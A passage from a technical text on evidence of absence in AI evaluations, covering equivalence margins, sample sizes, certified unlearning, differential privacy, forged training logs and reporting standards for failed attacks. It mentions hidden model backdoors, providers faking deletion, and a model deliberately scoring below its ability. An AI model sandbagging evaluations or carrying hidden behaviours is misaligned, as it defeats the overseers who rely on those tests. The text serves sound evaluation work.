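| 200 | 0 points | −7.1 to 7.1 | No difference found | Not shown |
| 1,285 | 1.5 points | −1.3 to 4.3 | No difference found | Shown |
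| 1,285 | 3 points | 0.1 to 5.9 | Difference found | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 1.0 to 3.0 | Difference found | Shown |

The two models in the first row have identical scores, but the test is too small to support a claim of absence. In the last row, the unlearned model almost certainly has slightly more knowledge than the reference model, but the difference is within the allowed margin.

### How many questions an equivalence test needs

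If both models truly score p, the number of questions each must answer is about

n = (1.645 + z)² · 2p(1 − p) / m²,

where z depends on the power the evaluator wants. For a one-sided test with 80% power, z is 0.84. With p = 25% and m = 5 points, that gives 928 questions. If both tests have to reject 80% of the time, each can fail only 10% of the time, so z rises to 1.28 and the number to 1,285.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, tabulates the sample sizes needed to check that a model compressed to use less memory still performs like the original. The formula uses 0.84, the normal quantile for 80% power in a single test, but showing equivalence requires two one-sided tests to both reject. If the two models are equal, the tabulated sample sizes give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%, and reaching 80% would require samples about 39% larger.

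WMDP's biology set has just under 1,300 questions, which is only about enough for a 5-point margin. A 3-point margin would need about 3,570 questions. Relearning tests leave fewer questions for testing because they set some aside for fine-tuning. With 157 test questions, the number Deeb and Roger used, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is about 14 points.

These figures also assume that the models are exactly equal. If the unlearned model is really 1 point better than the reference, the one-sided test needs about 1,470 questions instead of 928. If it is 2 points better, the test needs about 2,640. The number of questions needed grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin.

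When both models answer the same questions, the uncertainty in Δ depends on how often exactly one of them is right, and that share replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. In 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh found a median share of 12%, which cut the required number of questions to about a quarter. Unlearning evaluations may not get the same reduction, because when two models guess independently on four-choice questions, exactly one is right 37.5% of the time, which equals 2p(1 − p). The required number falls only if the models make similar guesses, for example because both favour the longest option.

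A precise equivalence result can still miss a trace if it tests the wrong statistic. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their yes-or-no answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones with an AUC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing, and an equivalence test put their advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. A model fine-tuned to detect such changes, used as a positive control, got all 200 of its test cases right. But the equivalence test covered only the answers. In one of the eight models, the answer never varied, yet the confidence attached to it distinguished real alterations from sham ones with an AUC of 0.647.

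### Who sets the margin

Evaluators have to agree on the margin before they see the results. Anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick a number just above the upper limit and declare success. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

The developer should not choose the margin alone, because a wider margin makes the claim easier and cheaper to support. The people who would bear the harm, or a regulator acting for them, have more right to decide. The evaluator should explain what a proposed margin would permit and how much testing it would take.

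A margin of a few percentage points can allow a model to know facts about many patients. Suppose the company from the letters example tests its model with one four-choice question per patient. Knowing a fact raises the model's chance of answering correctly from 25% to 100%, a gain of 75 points, so a 5-point margin allows the model to know the facts about 67 of the 1,000 patients. If the patients would accept no more than 20, the margin has to be 1.5 points, and a one-sided test needs about 10,300 questions for each model. That is about ten questions per letter, and answers about the same letter will be correlated. The company probably can't support that claim with this kind of test, which is a reason to use another kind rather than widen the margin.

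In practice, however, the margin can be too small. If models retrained without the letters typically differ from one another by 2 points, a margin of 1 point would fail many clean models.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose that studies of whether AI helps people do harm start from the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They give a fivefold increase in performance as an example and ask for at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. If the result isn't significant, they want an equivalence test before anyone claims safety. A fivefold margin seems generous when many people already succeed without AI, since a success rate could rise from 5% to almost 25% and still fall within it.

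The amount of evidence to demand can also depend on how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts at even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A clean run then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. This takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe model's harm rate is 1% and the safe model's is half that. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it takes 92,097.

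### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use leading language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

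Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant (p = 0.76). What the trial rules out depends on how one expresses the effect:

| Measure | Observed | 95% interval | Effect the trial was planned around (18.8% to 40.4%) | Effect forecasters expected (12% to 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −1.4 points | −9.9 to 6.9 points | 21.6 points | 15 points |
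| Ratio | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.15 | 2.25 |

Both expected effects are well outside the interval for the difference but inside the interval for the ratio, because so few people succeeded in either group. Doubling a starting rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points, which is also just inside the interval for the difference.

The trial rules out a fivefold increase in successes, and it rules out an extra 10 successes per 100 novices under these conditions, but it does not rule out a doubling. The difference is the better guide to how many extra people would succeed at these tasks. For a harder project, where almost nobody would succeed unaided, the ratio is probably the better guide, and the trial's limit on the ratio is much less reassuring.

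Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped modestly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group reached the step in 21 of them. They pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it hardly supports the claim that AI made no difference.

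The result also shows only what these novices could get from these models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, although much of the work depended on how things looked. METR (2026) describes the trial as a snapshot of mid-2025, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* offers it as a baseline for later comparisons. Scale Labs reports that on computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI consistently beat novices with only the internet.

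### Power against an effect chosen beforehand

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, but only to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. Given the internet group's actual low success rate, they calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. These figures are useful because someone might care about a doubling or tripling whatever the trial found.

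Calculating the power to detect the effect that the trial *observed* adds nothing to the p-value. Here the trial was looking for a benefit and the observed effect was slightly negative, so the observed power is about 2%. If Z is the observed effect divided by its standard error, then in a one-sided test at the 5% level the observed power is approximately Φ(Z − 1.645) and the p-value is 1 − Φ(Z), so each determines the other. A result exactly on the threshold of significance has an observed power of 50%, and every nonsignificant result has less.

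Hoenig and Heisey showed in 2001 that using observed power to interpret a failure can make weaker evidence of absence look stronger. For example, two studies with equal standard errors might have Z = 0.5 and Z = 1.5, neither of which is significant. The second study is weaker evidence of absence because its observed effect is three times as large and its upper confidence limit is higher. But its observed power is also higher, about 44% compared with 13%, so someone who thinks high power makes a failure more convincing would take it as the better evidence. Once the data are in, the evaluator can compare the margin directly with the confidence interval, which shows which effects remain plausible.

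A power calculation is most useful before the study, when the evaluator can still change the number of participants. Suppose the true success rate for novices is 6.6% with or without AI. By a standard approximation for ratios, a trial would need about 120 people in each group to have a 95% chance of ruling out a fivefold increase. Ruling out a doubling would take about 640 in each group, more than eight times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

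## Evidence of absence that needs no attack

Ten thousand more failed prompts would tighten the upper limit on one attack's success rate, but not on any other attack's. Claiming that *no* attack could find the patients' letters requires an upper limit that covers every possible attack. That limit has to come from a proof about how the company made the model, because however many attacks fail, the next one might be better.

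### How much a guarantee rules out

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, as calculated earlier, no attack with a false positive rate of 1% can have a power above about 2.7%. At ε = 8, the same inequality gives a limit of 2,981 × 1%, which rules out nothing because power cannot exceed 100%. The companion inequality, with the two models swapped, allows a power of 99.97%, so the guarantee is practically useless at this false positive rate.

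A vacuous bound doesn't mean that a strong attack exists, because ε and δ only crudely summarize a trade-off curve. If the true curve is Gaussian, with ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001, then μ is about 1.67, and no attack with a false positive rate of 1% can have a power above about 25%. A developer who can prove the full curve should therefore report it. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) certifies unlearning with such a curve, for a test that may use every model the developer has released.

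### Retraining, whole or in parts

Retraining without the letters gives the strongest guarantee, with ε and δ both zero. The new model is a draw from the clean distribution, so no attack can do better than chance. But *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters.

The guarantee also assumes that nothing from the old model reaches the new one. A company that restarts from an old checkpoint, or trains on text generated by the old model, has not retrained in this sense.

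*Forget Unlearning* identifies the less obvious assumption that people's deletion requests don't depend on earlier models. Suppose the first model reveals, from one patient's letter, that a doctor made a serious mistake, and ten of the doctor's other patients then withdraw their letters. If the first patient withdraws too, a model retrained from scratch will lack all eleven letters, but the other ten are missing because of what the first one said, so their absence is a trace of it.

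Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper form of exact unlearning in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), which they call SISA training:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Add the shard's data in slices, and save the weights before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete an example, go back to the weights saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

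The result has the same distribution as sharded training without the example. The guarantee is exact, but the clean reference is a collection of small models, which may perform much worse than one large model. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the results were:

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
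| House numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

In the ImageNet figure, the model is counted as right if the correct label is among its top five guesses. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss to about 2 points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover that other data.

Sharding helps less as deletions accumulate. With 20 shards and letters assigned at random, deleting one letter affects one shard, deleting ten affects about eight, and deleting sixty affects about nineteen. The company's 1,000 letters would almost certainly be spread across all 20. If it had foreseen the objection and put every letter in one shard, it could have retrained only a twentieth of the system. More shards would reduce the retraining each deletion requires, but *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the developer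 must then train and maintain more models.

The saved weights are also a risk, because those from later slices still contain the trace. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) cites a distinction between matching retraining in everything the developer stores and matching it only in what outsiders can observe. A company that keeps its old weights can claim only the second kind of match.

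### Certified unlearning

In certified unlearning, the developer adjusts the existing model and proves that the result is close to a model retrained without the deleted data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard definition with ε and δ, but requires the developer to prove, rather than test, that it holds for every training set and every deleted example.

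Weights that nearly match those of a model retrained without the deleted data can still reveal that the data was used. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example affects only its own weight. If an example was not in the training data, its weight is exactly zero. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight to 0.0001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was in the training data.

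Their method for linear classifiers therefore adds noise. During training, the developer adds a random linear term to the loss. To delete an example, the developer estimates how far it pulled the weights and moves them back with one Newton step,

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

where w* is the original set of weights, Δ is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient, and H describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. This step leaves a small error. Guo and colleagues prove a limit on its size, and the random term hides any error within that limit.

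For logistic regression on about 100,000 examples with a regularisation strength of 0.01, their worst-case limit is 0.1. A guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.49, which typically shifts each weight by 0.0005 or less. But the limit grows in proportion to the number of deletions. Removing 1,000 letters one at a time would require 1,000 times as much noise, and the company must choose the amount before training.

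The proof also needs a loss with a single minimum, which large neural networks don't have. Some newer methods try to avoid such assumptions by fine-tuning with enough noise to erase any difference between starting points. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) explains why a guarantee this general can't ensure both good performance and fewer steps than retraining. The guarantee has to hold for every starting point, including random weights, and training from random weights to good performance is retraining. The method therefore can't be guaranteed to reach good performance in fewer steps than the fastest way to retrain.

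A useful certificate therefore has to rely on facts about how the developer trained the original model. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves the related result that no security proof for a method applied after training can hold for every training algorithm. It also warns against relying on certification alone. A loose version of the definition compares the unlearned model with the output of *some* algorithm that never saw the deleted data, so a method that always returns the same blank model passes.

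### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each example's effect on the model before anyone asks for a deletion. If DP-SGD, the noisy training method described earlier, has a proven ε of 1 per letter, then the model is already within ε = 1 of one trained without any given letter. Guo and colleagues point out that the developer can then satisfy the certified definition by doing nothing when asked to delete a letter.

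*Machine Unlearning* argues that differential privacy doesn't count as forgetting, because each example's contribution is small but never zero. That objection is decisive if the company promised exact deletion, but differential privacy is sufficient if the company promised only that nobody could tell whether a letter was used, beyond a stated ε.

As of September 2025, the largest openly released language model trained this way from the start was Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The model performed much worse than a Gemma 3 model of the same size without the guarantee, scoring 11.2% compared with 39.8% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The report compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

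The guarantee is for one sequence, and the training data contained some documents up to seven times. The VaultGemma team states that repeated sequences count as separate units. When a passage appears in k sequences, the guarantee for all of them together weakens to kε:

| Sequences containing the passage | ε for all of them | Highest power at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
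| 2 | 4 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 7 | 14 | Over 99.99% |

These figures leave out δ, which also grows but stays small. By the third copy, the guarantee rules out almost nothing at this false positive rate.

With ε = 1 for each of the 1,000 letters, the company can tell each patient that their own letter made little difference. It can't say that the letters together left no trace, because the same arithmetic gives a bound of ε = 1,000 for all of them. It also can't reassure a patient whose diagnosis appears in eight letters, because the bound for that diagnosis is ε = 8.

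The VaultGemma team also ran an attack. They gave the model 50-token openings from about a million training samples, checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens, and found no exact or near match. If the samples were a random draw from the roughly 13 billion training sequences, the rule of three would still allow up to about 38,000 memorised sequences. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the test fits the per-record guarantee but probably misses the sequences most likely to be memorised. Repeated passages are the obvious place to look, because the guarantee is weakest there.

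A differential privacy proof also assumes that the code does what the proof describes. Lower bounds on ε from an audit can expose a bug that breaks the privacy guarantee, but they can't confirm that the code has no such bug.

### Knowledge that remains after the data is gone

Even exact deletion covers only the documents on the list. If the company retrains without a patient's letter but keeps a pharmacist's note about the same prescription, the model can still learn the prescription. The guarantee still holds because the clean reference also learns the prescription from that note.

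A model can also infer facts that its training data doesn't contain. Levodopa is mainly a treatment for Parkinson's disease, so a model trained on ordinary medical textbooks can guess the diagnosis of a patient who takes it. A user can also supply missing information later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology from a passage in the prompt. A proof that information was absent from the training data can therefore rule out that data as the source of a model's help, but it can't show that the model *can't help* with something.

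### The same weights from different data

All these guarantees describe a procedure, but an outsider usually receives only a model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the model's weights can't show that the company followed the procedure, because the same weights could have come from training with or without the deleted example.

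Their argument relies on averaging during neural network training. At each step, the training program takes a batch of b examples, computes a weight change for each one, and applies the average. If the individual changes have total variance σ², the probability that a batch's average lies further than t from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bt²). So as b grows, almost any two batches produce nearly the same step.

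Now suppose the company logs the weights and the batch at each step of training. A verifier repeats each step and accepts the log if the result matches the recorded weights within a small tolerance, which allows for rounding differences between computers. A dishonest company can *forge* the log without changing any weights. It replaces each batch that contains a deleted letter with a batch that has no deleted letters but gives almost the same step. The new log then shows how the company could have reached its existing model without the letters.

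Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small classifier of handwritten digits by sampling many batches and keeping the closest match. With batches of about 1,000, the weights from the forged steps differed from the recorded ones by around 10⁻⁶. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the substitutes came from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images.

They conclude that unlearning is not well defined as a property of weights, or of a log of weights. A company can only claim to have run a particular algorithm, and must let someone check that it did. In their view, this applies to certified methods too, since a certificate for one algorithm is worthless if the company ran another.

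### How far the forging argument reaches

The argument defeats any definition that counts a model as unlearned if training without the data could have produced it. It is much weaker against the standard definition, which depends on how likely each model is. A fair coin can land heads 1,000 times in a row, so that result can't prove that a coin has two heads, but nobody would bet on the coin being fair. Similarly, if a model can recite 1,000 private letters, its weights are overwhelming evidence that it trained on them, even if some bizarre sequence of other batches could have produced the same weights.

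Thudi and colleagues do claim that forging can match whole distributions of models, but the company would have to consult the deleted letters when choosing its batches. The standard definition compares the model with a fixed training procedure whose choice of batches doesn't depend on those letters, so training on forged batches doesn't count as a clean reference.

Their conclusion about auditing still holds. The company has only one model, and a single draw can't show which distribution it came from. If the model doesn't recite anything, the evidence that it is clean has to include how the company made it.

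Baluta and colleagues later disputed how easily a company could forge a log. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), they give conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a given training step, and every checkpoint they sampled met those conditions. Their result concerns exact matches, so it is consistent with Thudi and colleagues' theorem, which allows some error at each step and lets the forger collect unlimited new data and use ever larger batches.

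Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much error an honest log contains. At standard precision, repeating a step on the same kind of processor gave errors of at most about 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁸ for the digit classifier. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest ones. A verifier who knows how large honest errors are would easily catch such a forgery.

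Replacing one example is harder to catch. With batches of 100 and a low-precision number format, some forgeries had errors about as large as honest ones. The tolerance is also hard to set when the verifier has different hardware. Suliman and colleagues saw honest errors of up to 10⁻⁶ between two types of processor for the digit classifier, so a verifier who set a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest company. Thudi and colleagues' best forgeries also had errors of about 10⁻⁶.

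*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, 2025) proves, under some regularity assumptions, that a randomly drawn example would almost never work as a forgery. Under those assumptions, an accidental forgery is very unlikely, but a dishonest company would deliberately search for examples that work.

### Providers who cheat

A company can avoid the problem of rounding errors by actually retraining, but with batches chosen to imitate the deleted data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024). At each step, the company draws a batch from the full data and replaces each deleted example in it, for instance with the most similar remaining example of the same class. The training log is genuine and contains no deleted data, so even a verifier who tolerates no error would accept it.

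It also passed a backdoor check, in which users plant images with a special pattern and a wrong label, ask for them to be deleted, and test whether the pattern still triggers the wrong label. The verifier accepted the dishonest models with a probability of 99.7% to 99.9%, almost exactly the same as for honestly retrained models.

Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that verification is fragile. It does show that these checks can't detect biased batches. Whether the provider kept much of the deleted data is another matter, as their scores on the deleted images suggest (F1, out of 100):

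| Model | Digits | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Honest retraining | 96.4 | 83.6 | 94.3 |
| Dishonest, batches matched by their effect on the weights | 98.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 |
| Dishonest, most similar images | 96.3 | 82.4 | 94.6 |

Only one of the six dishonest results is clearly above honest retraining. The backdoor check passed for a similar reason. The planted images were replaced with ordinary images that did belong to the class named by the wrong label, so the model never learned the pattern, and the verifier was right that the backdoor was gone. The provider gained little, because this method takes slightly longer than honest retraining.

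Zhang and colleagues' method that uses less computation edits the old log instead and keeps the original performance. But it fails the backdoor check, and most of its errors are just under 10⁻³, which only a verifier with a very loose error threshold would accept.

A provider that controls the model's answers can fake deletion more easily. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, leave the model unchanged and add a filter that detects the supposedly deleted examples and returns the kind of answer the model gives for similar examples it was not trained on. This method and a related one, which retrains only the model's final layer, passed output-based checks about 97% of the time. The filter detects only exact copies, so an auditor of the letters should also try versions with a few words changed.

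Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the model's internal activity before and after unlearning. Their test rejected over 99% of these fakes, as long as the provider's software reported the activity truthfully. But the test detects only a change in how the model processes the deleted data, and that can happen without the knowledge being removed, as it did with RMU in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

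*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide some behaviours in it that no efficient test will find.

The alternative is to check the training itself. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. It also adds defences against both ways of choosing substitute batches. One simple precaution is to fix the random choice of batches in advance, so the provider can't pick convenient ones after seeing which letters it has to delete. Even then, the proof covers only the training run the provider submits. It can't show that the provider has deleted its old model, or that the model answering users' questions is the one in the proof.

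## Reporting a failed attack

To judge a failed attack, readers need numbers that only the evaluator has, such as how often the same attack worked on models known to hold the trace. Without these numbers, readers can't tell a strong negative result from a weak one. A form with nine fields covers most of what they need.

### A form with nine fields

| Field | What the evaluator writes | What it prevents |
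|---|---|---|
| Claim and hypotheses | The exact model version, and what "present" and "absent" mean for this test | Testing a model's outputs and then announcing something about its weights |
| Access and budget | What the attacker could see and change, with the hours, tokens, data and training runs available | Applying a result about typed prompts to someone who has the weights |
| Attacks tried | Every attack, including abandoned ones, with the reason for dropping each and whether it had already run on the target | Hiding an attack that succeeded |
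| Trials | What counts as one trial, how many there were and how many succeeded | Counting five campaigns of 100 prompts as 500 trials |
| Controls | Successes and attempts on positive controls and on clean references | Trusting an attack that never works, or one that works on every model |
| Power | How often the attack finds a trace of a stated size, at a stated false positive rate | Hiding a weak attack behind its average accuracy |
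| Confidence limit | The largest effect that fits the results, with the confidence level | Treating zero successes as a rate of zero |
| Margin | The largest effect that counts as absence, who chose it and when | Choosing the margin after seeing the results |
| Not tested | Kinds of access, attack and trace that the evaluator left out | Assuming that the test covered them |

Abandoned attacks are the easiest item to leave out of a report, and there is a defensible reason to omit them. If ten independent attacks each have a 5% false positive rate, at least one will raise a false alarm on about 40% of clean models. An evaluator may therefore discount one success out of ten in good faith, but a dishonest evaluator can use the same argument to hide a real detection. Naming the main attack before anyone runs it on the target removes most of the opportunity to do this.

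The last field matters because tests tend to cluster where testing is easy. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Most of the six weren't designed to test for danger (one measures common sense), and the result doesn't reflect what developers test privately. But a developer that reported only clean results on these benchmarks would offer no evidence about those three capabilities, and a reader might not notice.

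### The form filled in

Suppose the company with the patients' letters had chosen 1,000 of its 2,000 letters at random and fine-tuned an existing language model on them. The patients object, and the company runs its unlearning procedure. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so the auditor can train other models for comparison.

The auditor makes positive controls by repeating the whole process five times, secretly leaving 40 letters off the deletion list each time. The resulting models have been through unlearning but still hold those letters. The clean references are five models fine-tuned on the company's other data.

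| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and hypotheses | Model version 3.1. Present: at least 20 of the 1,000 deleted letters are as recognisable as letters that nobody unlearned. Absent: fewer than 20 are |
| Access and budget | Token probabilities through an interface, without the weights. 64 comparison models. Two people for four weeks |
| Attacks tried | Main attack: a separate two-sided test for each letter, chosen using the controls. Abandoned before reaching the target: one loss threshold for all letters, which flagged only 18 of the 200 letters left in the positive controls |
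| Trials | One letter is one trial. The attack flagged 12 of the 1,000 deleted letters and 10 of the 1,000 that the company never used |
| Controls | Positive: 150 of 200 letters flagged, with 27 to 33 of 40 in each model. Clean: 52 of 5,000 |
| Power | 75% for each exposed letter at a false positive rate of about 1%. Lower limit 68% |
| Confidence limit | At most 18 exposed letters, with 95% confidence |
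| Margin | 20 letters, agreed with the patients' representatives before the test |
| Not tested | Fine-tuning, questions about facts in the letters, fainter traces, other runs of the unlearning procedure |

The limit of 18 combines the results on the target with those on the controls. The attack flagged deleted letters 0.2 percentage points more often than unused ones, and the true difference could be as high as 1.2 points. An exposed letter is at least 67 points more likely to be flagged than a clean one. Dividing 1.2 by 67 gives 1.8%, or 18 letters in 1,000. (Each of the two limits has 97.5% confidence, which gives at least 95% overall.)

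If the auditor had used the abandoned attack and got the same counts on the target, the limit would have been roughly 270 letters. A report that gave only the 12 and the 10 would look identical in both cases.

This audit would pass a clean model about 80% of the time and would pass a model with 20 exposed letters at most about 1% of the time. The company therefore has about a 20% chance of failing even if its model is clean. It could reduce that risk with more unused letters or a better attack.

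The company could support this conclusion with the data:

> With 95% confidence, no more than 18 of the 1,000 deleted letters are still as recognisable to our attack as letters we never unlearned. The patients' representatives had agreed to accept fewer than 20. We did not test whether fine-tuning brings the letters back.

This one overstates them:

> We have permanently removed the letters, and nobody can recover them from the model.

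The audit couldn't have supported that sentence even if the attack had flagged nothing, because nobody examined the weights and the confidence limit would still have been above zero.

A communications department might prefer a third version:

> Extensive testing with state-of-the-art methods found no evidence that the model retains patient data.

The statement is true, but it would have been equally true of the original audit, in which the program did about as well as random guessing. It doesn't specify an attack, a limit, or a result that would have counted against the company, so a patient who reads it learns almost nothing.

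### Kaur's template and STREAM

Two published standards cover many of the same points. Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields, which a laboratory would complete once for each harm category and model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

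Kaur's template is the stronger of the two on statistics. It requires laboratories to report the trial unit, the correlation between related prompts, the attack's success rates on capable and incapable models, and the resulting likelihood ratio. It also has a field for harms so rare that no feasible number of clean prompts could rule them out. In that case, the laboratory should say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Despite its name, the "observed power" field is for power against an effect chosen in advance.

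The template records the general type of procedure, but it has no field for abandoned attacks or for the attacker's access and budget. It also records the success rate on positive controls as a single number. The nine-field form uses counts instead, because readers can't tell from a rate of 0.9 whether the attack succeeded 9 times in 10 or 900 times in 1,000.

Kaur writes that a laboratory already holds the data needed for every field, which seems too optimistic. Measuring how often an attack succeeds on incapable models requires having such models, and Kaur's list of limitations includes that rate as the harder of the two rates to estimate.

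STREAM is much better on elicitation. For full credit, a developer must describe the prompts, tools, fine-tuning data, sampling settings and limits on tokens or time, and say which safeguards were active. It must also state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether it set them before running the test. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' sample answers, a fictional developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skills.

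STREAM has no criterion for positive controls or statistical power. It mainly compares models with humans, which helps readers interpret a score but doesn't show whether the elicitation would have revealed a capable model's ability. For example, a model that could score 80% but deliberately scores 50% still falls below the undergraduates. As McCaslin and colleagues stress, STREAM also covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can satisfy every criterion while describing a badly flawed test.

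Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, chosen for their unusual detail and published before STREAM. Of the 23 applicable criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation and a statement of what would have falsified the developer's conclusion.

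One of their examples shows how an omitted detail can hide a change in capability. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. The test's designers later ran the harder version they recommend, in which a model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. From the first result alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

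Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Any laboratory has both numbers as soon as the test ends, so difficulty can't explain leaving them out.

A developer that already follows STREAM would mainly need to add its controls, the power of its tests and the attacks it abandoned to its report. STREAM doesn't cover red-team campaigns or unlearning audits, so Kaur's template is the better starting point for those.

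### "Did not cross", "cannot rule out" and "ruled out"

Developers use several phrases to report a negative finding, and the phrases mean different things. Suppose a developer considers a score of 50% on some test dangerous, and its model gets 90 of 200 questions right, or 45%. The model *did not cross* the threshold. But the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true score is about 51%, so the developer *cannot rule out* that its true score is at least 50%. If the model had got 450 of 1,000 right, the limit would be about 48%, and the developer could say it had *ruled out* a score of 50% for this test and this way of eliciting answers.

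"Cannot rule out" doesn't mean that the capability is there. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons at the level its policy calls ASL-3, so it released the model with the safeguards for that level. This treats the capability's presence as the null hypothesis, so the developer has to apply the safeguards when the evidence against the capability is weak.

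In February 2026, the company adopted a policy that puts less emphasis on "rule-in/rule-out" thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An overall assessment can include evidence that no single score captures, but outsiders will find it harder to work out what result would have changed the decision.

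Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, is an example of the newer style. Its executive summary says "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" (those related to known chemical and biological weapons) "but not CB-2 capabilities" (those related to novel ones). The word "treat" describes a decision, and Anthropic's stated reasons for it are that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying for CB-2".

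The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its account of an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult scientific problems. Here is how the two findings compare with the nine fields:

| Field | Opus 5.5, executive summary | Mythos 5.2, passages quoted by Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and hypotheses | Partly: names the capability, but no result that would show it | Partly: gives feasibility scores, but no score that would trigger the threshold |
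| Access and budget | No | Partly: refers to 16 hours per task |
| Attacks tried | No | Partly: two scenarios |
| Trials | No | Partly: 16 participants in each scenario |
| Controls | Partly: compares it with Mythos 5.1 | Partly: compares it with Opus 5.5 |
| Power | No | No |
| Confidence limit | No | No |
| Margin | No | No |
| Not tested | No | Partly: reports problems with tools |

An executive summary has no room for nine fields on every finding, which partly explains the gaps in the middle column. A single figure for the margin or the confidence limit would still fit.

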